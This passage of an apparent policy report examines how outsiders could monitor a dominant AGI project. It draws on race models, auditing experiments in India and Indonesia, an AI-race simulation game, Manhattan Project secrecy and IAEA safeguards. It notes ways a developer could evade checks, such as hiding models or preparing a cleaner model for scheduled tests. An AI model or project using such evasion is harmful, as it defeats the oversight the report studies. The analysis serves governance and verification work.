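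*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is about a related difficulty: almost every military technology also has civilian uses that states don't want to give up. The same is true of AI chips. A simple ban on large computing clusters would be easy to check, but it would stop the project from serving its ordinary users.

An AI method is also harder to protect than the model implies. In the model, if B dislikes what the monitors are learning, it can shut them out, and A then loses the advantage that monitoring gave it. This makes sense for troop positions and guard rotas, which B can change, but not for an algorithmic secret, which a rival still knows after its monitors leave. The rival can also benefit without starting a war, by using the secret to train a better AI model.

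Coe and Vaynman think that a neutral examiner that reported only on compliance would in principle remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to believe that the examiner would report violations and that nobody had infiltrated its staff. The United States reportedly did infiltrate the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. A rival would also want to hire any of the examiner's staff who had learned a valuable training method.

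### Delay and secret breakouts in models from 2026

Publicity has a different function when competitors can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

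Both firms would be safe if they kept to the speed of safety research, which is called pacing in the model. Whether they do depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how risky it is to race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because the danger is too small to make restraint worthwhile. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

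In an extension of the model, each firm can hide its newest models for a time L before deploying them, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazard, pacing can be sustained only if L stays below some limit. One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. With these values, and if the hazard is assumed to be constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. The paper's formula then gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.04 when the hazard is 0.55, 0.27 when it is 0.75 and 0.87 when it is 0.95. The unit of delay is the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. Prompt disclosure of internal models is therefore most valuable when the hazard is only just large enough to justify restraint. When the hazard is above the middle range, pacing can be sustained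 with any delay.

The 2013 model reaches a different result because its teams choose once and can't punish each other, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages recklessness. In this model, the same knowledge lets each firm make its restraint conditional on the other's. But the result assumes that the two firms start level, and a competitor years behind a dominant project could hardly deter it by threatening to race.

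Detection also has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development, to find how closely they must monitor each other. In most versions one country is six months behind, but in one version both have stopped at the same advanced stage, an AI that can automate coding. A country that secretly continues then takes the lead immediately. If being ahead is enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring deters it from continuing. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that B can arm only a little in each period, which gives A time to react. That assumption is reasonable for warships but doubtful for a project whose AI speeds up its own research.

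*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when self-interest would lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, but leaves each country's uncertainty about the gap between them to future work.

### Which assumptions fit a commanding lead

The average risks in the race models are a poor guide to a dominant project, because the averages include many near ties. The results for large gaps are more relevant, and they suggest that publishing capabilities does little harm. But in those models, a rival only learns how capable the leader is. Disclosing a training method would also make the rival more capable. In the worked example, a method that raised the weak team's capability from 0.3 to 1.0 would cut the leader's advantage from 1.2 to 0.5 and increase the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. The models therefore give some support for disclosing capabilities when a project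 is far ahead, but they don't support disclosing methods.

Even the comforting result for large gaps depends on how the laggard feels about losing. In the 2013 model, no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory, and a team that is far behind cannot win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets the weaker competitor use a risky technology before it has caught up. It finds that a rival will wait if it is moderately hostile or has little capability. But if the rival is highly hostile, a wider gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model. A foreign government that expected a dominant project to destroy its independence might well be that hostile, and news of the project's success could lead it to gamble on the risky technology.

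The leader could offer the laggard benefits in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other technical discoveries with a rival that gives up the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, whether this works depends on the size of the gap between the two. A dominant project would have plenty to offer, such as medical research or access to safe models, without handing over its training methods.

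The inspection model captures an important feature of a dominant project, which is that one side has something to hide and another wants to check. It fits less well on punishment. In the model, a state that catches B cheating can still attack B, arm itself or withdraw a valuable settlement. Once an AI project no longer needs its members' chips or money, they could not punish it by withholding them, so better detection would not deter it from cheating.

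None of the three main models covers the danger that a successful project will use its power against everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) comes closer. It models a state that obtains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to violate another state's sovereignty, and tries to convince the other state that it would not. Only the first state knows whether it would want to. In such games, a signal is convincing only if a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it. A dishonest project loses almost nothing by publishing a promise. It would risk much more by letting foreign observers read what its leaders ask the models to do, because the observers could raise the alarm while other states still had time to respond.

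## Field experiments on auditors and simulation games of an AI race

In Coe and Vaynman's model, closer monitoring improves detection. That is true only if inspectors report what they find, and an inspector who depends on the inspected party for her next contract has a reason not to. Economists have studied this problem in India and Indonesia by changing the rules for randomly chosen factories or villages and comparing them with the rest. Simulation games of an AI race have no comparison group.

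### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hire and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm can lose its licence for a false report and can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

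Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years and changed the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. Near the end of the second year, they sent engineers unannounced to repeat the auditors' measurements at some of the plants still under the ordinary system. The auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

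For the reformed half of the plants, the researchers made four changes.

| Change | How it worked | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random | A low fee would still not cover the measurements |
| Payment | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded | Auditors could keep the extra money and still not measure |
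| Re-checking | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings | A reputation for leniency would still win business |
| Accuracy bonus, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000 | Nobody could measure accuracy without re-checks |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The changes reduced this by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 16 to 31), to about 5%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the reduction.

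Every plant in the reformed half got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The best clue is that reported pollution at these plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary) when the bonus began. The auditors probably became more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

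The effect on pollution itself is less certain. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.41, but capping the few most extreme readings reduces the estimate to 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants were also the most likely to face serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, compared with fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

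### Why extra inspections achieved little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, which ran at the same time but concerned the regulator's own inspectors. It covered 960 plants, according to a summary under the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

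The regulator already had some idea which plants to inspect. Half the plants received less than one ordinary inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits went to all sorts of plants, most of which had no violation bad enough to bring a heavy penalty. If five plants in a hundred are extreme polluters, an inspector who chooses at random will need twenty visits on average to find one. In a working paper of the same name, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the ordinary group.

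In the published version, Duflo and colleagues calculate that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little. They also conclude that the regulator was skilled at choosing targets but had poor information about pollution. Better measurements would have helped it more than additional random visits.

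Random selection worked well in the audit experiment because it was used to check auditors, nearly all of whom had the same motive to please their clients. In an AGI project, observers who know the work could choose which training runs and access records to examine, and a separate team could repeat a random sample of their checks. A few random inspections of the project itself would still be useful, because its managers could otherwise learn where the observers never look.

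### Official audits and open meetings in Indonesian villages

A consortium could rely on professional inspectors or give all its members the means to check the project themselves. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested both approaches in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to see how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent and found that, on average, about a quarter of the money was missing.

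Some villages learned before construction that government auditors were certain to come, up from the usual 4% chance, and would read out their findings at a public meeting. Separately, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for their spending. Village heads could normally pack these meetings with supporters, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited. In some villages the invitations came with anonymous comment forms, and an outsider read a summary of the answers aloud. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Olken's standard errors.

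| What the village received | Change in missing spending, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A certain audit | −9 | −18 to −1 |
| Invitations | −3 | −9 to +3 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −3 | −9 to +4 |
| Invitations and forms, sent through schools | −6 | −15 to +2 |
| Invitations and forms, sent through neighbourhood heads | +1 | −7 to +9 |

Only the audits had a clear effect on average. This is evidence for official checking, but it doesn't prove that audits work better than participation, since the six-point difference between audits and invitations could easily be due to chance.

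Even when an audit was certain, about 20% of the money disappeared. The auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as missing receipts, that rarely prove theft. The threat of an audit worked best on village heads who faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% went missing in their villages. Audits may also have shifted corruption into hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the person running the project became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. An AI project whose inspectors count only large training runs might similarly put more of its effort into small ones.

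The invitations increased attendance by about 40%. Missing wages appeared to fall, but missing materials did not. Villagers seemed to know more about the stolen materials than about the stolen wages, so Olken thinks motive explains the difference. Labourers came because they wanted to defend their own pay, whereas everybody lost a little when a road got too little gravel. Members of an AI consortium might likewise watch their own share of its computing power more closely than a danger they all face.

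Comment forms seemed to help only when schools distributed them. Neighbourhood heads apparently gave the forms to people who liked the project, and the answers were more favourable even though more money was missing. Questions from member states and complaints from employees should therefore reach the inspectors without passing through the project's managers.

Olken's averages may also understate how much participation can help. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that participation reduced missing spending substantially in villages with no audit, but had no effect in audited ones. They argue that people check less themselves when a credible auditor is doing it for them. If so, the members of a consortium that appointed inspectors might pay less attention to the reports. The reanalysis is a draft that divides the sample into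 smaller groups, so it is weaker evidence than the overall effect of the audits.

### How players behaved in a simulated AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Its evidence is what three senior facilitators remembered when a specialist questioned them systematically.

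The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

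The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement in which states with opposing ideologies guarantee each other's autonomy. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. This suggests that rivals might tolerate a dominant project if they trusted it to leave them alone, though such an agreement would also need verification. The games are less informative about a long lead, because several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.

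A game like this can show planners a move they hadn't considered, such as stealing weights while negotiating an agreement to slow down. But it can't show how likely that move is, because the designers decide how difficult theft is and what it gains, and a player who steals risks nothing outside the game. The game was partly intended to make people aware of catastrophic risks, which may influence how participants play and what facilitators remember. To find out whether inspectors reduce deception, the organisers would have to include them in a random half of many games. Even then, they would be measuring the effect on players, who may not behave like governments.

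### Payment, assignment and re-checking in a single project

The payment rule is the easiest to apply to an AGI project. Members could pay fixed contributions into a fund that pays evaluators the same amount whatever they report. Today's AI developers generally invite their own evaluators. The ordinary system in Gujarat shows that strict rules and qualified auditors may not be enough when the client can hire someone more lenient. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but a single project that chose its own evaluators would create the same conflict of interest. The fee would also have to cover the work, which might mean months of reading code and records.

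Random assignment is harder for an AI project than it was in Gujarat, because far fewer organisations can evaluate an advanced AI system than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the first year of the experiment. An outside body could still choose individual evaluators and decide how long they stay. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's affairs. Olken suggests frequent rotation, because repeated dealings may make auditors easier to bribe. Bank and nuclear regulators face the same trade-off with their resident inspectors. If there is only one project, only the outside body should be able to dismiss an evaluator, because an evaluator who was dismissed couldn't do comparable work elsewhere.

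Having a second team re-check the tests would let more people see the project's secrets, because that team would need much of the same access as the first. It could limit the exposure by repeating only a small sample of tests on site. It should come unannounced and test the systems that staff actually use. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit. An AI developer could likewise prepare a cleaner version of a model for a scheduled test.

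Pollution is also much easier to measure than most of what matters about an AI system. Two engineers can sample the same chimney within days and expect roughly similar readings, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. The number of chips in a data centre and the text of a model's instructions are almost as easy to check. But honest experts may disagree about whether a model has a secret loyalty or could help someone build a weapon, so a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward evaluators for guessing its opinion. Paying bonuses only for accurate counts and records would be safer.

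With only one project to inspect, the members would also lack the comparisons that made these experiments possible. They could still pick training runs at random for a second review and see whether reports on those runs become more accurate. But staff and evaluators would move between runs, as some audit firms moved between the two groups of plants, and a handful of runs would provide little evidence. The members also could not assume that truthful reports would change the project's behaviour. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and Indonesian villagers could vote out their village head, but the members might have no comparable power over a project that no longer needed them.

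## Who was told about the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project depended on Congress for its money, while a finished AGI project might not need outsiders in this way. In other respects it closely resembles a secret, dominant programme, since the German bomb programme never came near a weapon. The Manhattan Project's leaders gave different amounts of information to their own workers, a few members of Congress, British partners and eventually the public. A single case can show that an arrangement is possible, such as hiding more than a billion dollars of spending from nearly the whole legislature, but not how often it would work or what would have happened if the leaders had told more people. The war also made people unusually willing to accept secrecy without an explanation.

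### Compartmentalisation under General Groves

In March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt sent a note to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime scientific research, authorising work on an actual weapon and demanding "absolute secrecy". Officials eventually took this to mean hiding even the existence of a secret, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a collection of archival papers. General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, enforced the order through compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what they needed for their jobs.

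Bush also saw recruitment as a way to keep secrets. The Navy had refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions. Bush overruled it, partly because a scientist who might talk was less dangerous inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it. He thought it might one day make sense to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject. An AGI project could likewise hire the researchers best able to check its claims, and this would look like ordinary recruitment.

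*How nuclear information has been hidden* (Harris, 2021) notes that many physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, thought secrecy contradicted scientific ideals. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wrote rules in June 1943 that allowed more exchange of information than Groves wanted but less than most of the scientists wanted.

Compartmentalisation could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what the uranium was for, so they did not know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist on telling them. Nobody can say how many months the policy delayed the project overall, because no comparable project ran without it.

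Secrecy kept most of the workforce ignorant, which was an achievement with about 120,000 people employed at once. It was less effective against informed outsiders. Seven Indian scientists who toured the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant, and told alarmed officials that any technical person could have worked out what was going on. Secrecy also failed against spies whose jobs gave them a broad view of the project. But according to Wellerstein, the project's leaders also wanted to keep it from Congress, which could cut its funding or force a public debate, whereas the Germans probably couldn't stop it even if they learned of it.

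### What members of Congress learned

Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in defence spending. In June 1943 it began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the project was building its plutonium plant, Hanford. Groves had the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, ask Truman to leave the site alone. *Truman* (2005) reproduces a transcript of their telephone call, in which Stimson described himself as one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about the matter. This was a huge exaggeration, but Truman could not check it and said he needed to hear nothing more. According to *Harry Truman*, a page from the US Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI), he agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility.

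Officials first funded the Manhattan Project with money Congress had approved for other military purposes. By 1944 the project needed more than they could get that way, so they asked congressional leaders for $800 million. The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, found that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. Stimson and Bush brought General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, to the House meeting because legislators admired him. One senator was telephoned an hour before the Senate meeting and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before.

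The officials asked the leaders to hide the money and to discourage questions about it. The money went into the military budget as "expediting production", and Edmondson found no record of anyone on the floor asking what the phrase meant. In practice, the briefings helped the project avoid scrutiny by everyone else. The leaders themselves learned the project's purpose, which a budget figure would not have told them. But they had no technical staff and heard only from people who wanted the money, so they could hardly judge whether the project would work or needed that much.

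Other members received much less. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, described the difficulty in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). That February he had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and had refused to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object. But Representative Albert Engel, a Republican who regularly inspected military sites for waste, threatened to oppose the funding. He had heard that the work involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year, and he threatened to repeat such rumours in public.

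Patterson and Groves met Engel and two colleagues on 24 February. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project, but that the country's best scientists and companies backed it. Afterwards he recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and suggested a visit by two senators and two representatives chosen by congressional leaders for their discretion. Engel eventually toured Oak Ridge with a few other members. Groves claimed they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson warns against simply accepting this claim, and she found no record of what Engel thought.

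Engel got this far because he could threaten the budget and was willing to be a nuisance. He got answers to his questions about waste, and a tour of the buildings might be a good way to answer those. The tour wouldn't have helped him decide whether the country should build the bomb or how to use it.

Roosevelt never told Truman about the bomb, even after Truman became vice president in January 1945. When Roosevelt died in April, Stimson had to explain the project to Truman, whom he had turned away two years earlier. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports from a British scientist since at least 1942.

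### British scientists as residents

Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the terms of British participation at Quebec in August 1943. The preamble in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the reasons for cooperating as speed and avoiding the waste of building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against third parties or give them information about it without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would receive after the war.

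Scientists working on the same research problem could exchange results fully, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants required special arrangements. A State Department paper quotes the condition that these arrangements be "necessary or desirable" for finishing the project quickly. According to the encyclopaedia article *Quebec Agreement*, negotiators argued about the procedures until December, and Groves could use the vague wording to enforce compartmentalisation. No British scientist worked at Hanford.

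About two dozen members of the British Mission worked in groups with Americans at Los Alamos. Rudolf Peierls led a group on the theory of implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. James Tuck proposed shaping the explosives like lenses to focus the blast inwards, and Otto Frisch led experiments on how much material a bomb would need.

The British scientists at Los Alamos resembled embedded observers in that they worked inside the laboratory continuously and belonged to another government's mission. But their task was to help build the bomb, and nobody had asked them to check whether the Americans were keeping any promises. They learned a lot about the project through this work, because their colleagues couldn't hide the design from people who were calculating it. They also took much of that knowledge home. William Penney, who had studied blast damage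 for the project, later led the team that built Britain's own bomb. An AGI project that gave observers useful research to do would probably keep them better informed but lose more algorithmic secrets.

Britain's right of consent was weaker in practice than on paper. British representatives approved the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, when the preparations were nearly complete and refusal would have caused a serious quarrel with the ally that had paid for almost all of the project.

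### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

Peierls's group included Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain and become a British subject. Groves had relied on Britain to vet its own people. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and was sentenced to fourteen years. He admitted to spying since 1942, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, a page by MI5, the British security service.

The case of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, is the obvious argument against resident outsiders. If a partner chooses the observers, the project depends on that partner's vetting. But excluding the British would not have kept Soviet spies out of Los Alamos, since two Americans there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union.

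Most estimates of the time that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union fall between six months and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, told a visitor planning a film that spies like Fuchs had saved one or two years at most, as the visitor recalls in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years, and History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives two years "even by conservative estimates". The physicist Frank Close, who wrote a biography of Fuchs, makes the strongest claim but gives no number. He judges that Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*.

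The witnesses to how much spying helped the Soviet bomb project had reputations at stake. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit for the bomb, and the scientists responded by publishing secret records of their own work. The scientists accepted that the spies had steered them away from false trails, but said they still had many questions to solve themselves. In 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The Soviet test came earlier, in 1949, but that doesn't establish how much spying helped, because the CIA might have underestimated Soviet scientists.

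All these estimates are short partly because the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, reactors and explosives. A rival that stole an AI training method but lacked the chips to use it would face a comparable delay, but stolen weights could save the rival much more of the work.

### Bohr, Franck and telling the Soviet Union first

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who escaped from occupied Europe and visited Los Alamos, thought that the Western monopoly on the bomb would be temporary and an arms race would follow. In a memorandum of July 1944, he argued that the Western allies should tell the Soviet Union about the project before they used the bomb, while the wartime alliance still held, and open talks about international control. He wanted to keep the design secret until there was some system of control. An AGI project following the same approach would disclose its capability and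 plans but keep its methods secret until such a system existed.

Bohr saw both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. Churchill distrusted him and didn't want to give up an advantage, while Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic. But in September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and signed a note in which they rejected telling the world about the project and called for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Stimson, who knew that the Soviet Union was spying on the project, had a different objection. Keeping silent troubled him, but he wrote in his diary at the end of the year that he didn't want to confide in Stalin without getting something valuable in return.

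In June 1945, a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, tried again with a narrower proposal. They argued in their report that Soviet scientists could repeat the work within a few years whatever the Americans concealed, and that other countries would find it hard to trust later American proposals for control if the United States began by bombing a city without warning. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

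The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence as the committee's scientific panel. The panel reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. This didn't address the Chicago scientists' main concern, which was the years after the war. The panel did advise telling the Soviet Union and other allies beforehand that the weapon was nearly ready. At Potsdam in July, Truman mentioned to Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

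Stalin already knew about the project, so Bohr's disclosure would have given away less than Churchill feared and might also have earned less trust than Bohr hoped. It could still have started talks about control before Hiroshima. It is impossible to know whether Stalin would have accepted any limit on his own programme, but there are good reasons to doubt it, since he would have had to admit inspectors to a country that kept far less important things secret.

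### The Smyth Report

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official history of the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it, had been writing the history since 1944. Bush and his colleague James Conant wanted citizens to know enough to take part in decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted to show the project's workers what they could discuss. Around 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and he feared that without clear limits they would reveal its secrets bit by bit (Wellerstein 2017, *The Smyth Report*). They could talk about anything in the report, but the Espionage Act would apply to the rest.

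*Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter in a handbook for American officials, gives the rule for choosing the contents. A fact had to pass all three tests below, and there were two ways to pass each one.

| Test | One way to pass | The other way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Value to readers | It helps explain the project as a whole | It has real scientific interest and would help American scientists |
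| Already within reach | Competent scientists generally know it | They could work it out from what they know, plus the fact that the project succeeded |
| Help to a bomb-maker | It has no real bearing on producing bombs | Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year |

The last test is the most useful to copy because it measures how much work a disclosure would save a rival. Its limit suited a weapon that required enormous factories, but an AGI project would need a much shorter one. An AI training method that fifteen researchers could find within a year would pass the original test, even though a year might be the project's entire lead.

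These tests made the Smyth Report lopsided. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the censors removed implosion and most of the chemistry and metallurgy but left the basic physics. Hanford got two paragraphs, though it had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves wanted more people named in the text so that scientists would not reveal secrets while claiming credit. Readers came away thinking that physicists had made the bomb, with little sense of the work done by thousands of chemists and engineers. Any public report whose contents a project selects for security can give a wrong general impression in this way, even if every statement in it is accurate.

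Officials still disagreed about publishing the report four days before Hiroshima. The British, whose consent was required under the Quebec Agreement, objected that it would help the Soviet Union. They agreed under pressure, and Truman himself approved the release after both bombings. A consortium that let each member veto disclosures would have the same difficulty whenever one member was more cautious than the others.

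A Soviet publisher brought out a Russian translation of the Smyth Report early in 1946. Spies had already supplied better information on the bomb's design, but Soviet officials showed the spies' reports to very few people. A published book could guide the many engineers who had no access to those reports, especially by showing which ways of making bomb material had worked. How much time this saved is unknown. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, written in 1962, Smyth judged that neither the published information nor the espionage had mattered much compared with the known principles and the proof at Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. He noted that the report had left out secrets of great practical value, such as the barriers used to enrich uranium and an effect in the reactors that almost stopped Hanford from working.

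Smyth was defending his own book, and one of his arguments is weak. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had quickly built a hydrogen bomb although the United States had released no official information about it. But the Nuclear Museum notes that Fuchs had passed on information about the hydrogen bomb too, so this example doesn't show that the Soviets could have succeeded without American help. Smyth's stronger argument is that the report helped public debate at home. Without it, he doubted that the public could have debated who should control atomic energy, and he thought the decision might have been made by executive order.

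In November 1945 Groves asked a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman what else to release. It concluded that secrecy might be worthwhile if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country over twenty years. It sorted information into facts to release immediately, facts to release when war seemed less likely, and facts, such as the number of bombs, to withhold until the threat of atomic war had actually declined. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, by the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, which many outside scientists considered insignificant.

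### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress then replaced the wartime arrangements with the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947. The Act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, as Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Information about weapons and the production of bomb material became "restricted data" unless the commissioners decided that publishing it would not harm the country's defence and security, and they released relatively little.

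The Act also ended British access. Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments chose to end it. Minutes published by the State Department show that in late 1945 Groves and Sir John Anderson, who chaired the British government's advisory committee on atomic energy, were still drafting terms to replace the Quebec Agreement. But hardly anyone in Congress knew of these promises, and senior members learned about the Quebec Agreement only in 1947. Britain had contributed scientists and accepted American control of the plants, relying on an agreement that Congress had never seen and did not feel bound by. States joining an AGI consortium would be safer if the host country's legislature had publicly approved their rights of access.

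Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission by law to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1944 officials had chosen which legislators to brief and when, much as they still do when briefing a few congressional leaders on covert operations. After 1946 they had a continuing duty to inform a permanent committee, which could hire staff and learn the subject.

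*The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) recounts that by 1949 the committee was pushing hard for the hydrogen bomb. Better information had not turned it against the programme. The public first heard about the hydrogen bomb debate when Senator Edwin Johnson, a committee member, let the secret slip on a television show about whether there was too much atomic secrecy.

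## What inspectors saw and missed in arms control

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could demand information from officials of its own government. Arms control inspectors work in foreign countries, where they have only the rights an agreement grants them, and usually near secrets unrelated to that agreement. Their inspections have worked best when the banned items were large, rare or radioactive.

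### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, runs checks called safeguards to verify that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in one year, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

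Nuclear safeguards begin with a declaration, in which the country lists its nuclear material and facilities. Each plant then keeps accounts of its material. A store that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg at the end. Inspectors compare this figure with their own measurements and call any difference "material unaccounted for".

Small differences are normal, because no instrument is perfect and some material sticks to the pipes. The agency judges them against a significant quantity, roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, so ten bombs' worth could disappear without inspectors being able to prove it from the accounts.

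Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. Inspectors measure a container's contents once, seal it, and check the seal and the camera footage on later visits. As long as both are in order, inspectors have what the agency calls continuity of knowledge and don't need to measure the contents again.

Inspectors can't check everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, the contents of 5 are false and inspectors open 30. The chance that they miss the first false container is 70/100. If they miss it, 99 other containers remain, of which they leave 69 closed, so the chance that they also miss the second is 69/99. Continuing in this way gives

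P(detection) = 1 − (70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98 × 67/97 × 66/96) ≈ 0.84

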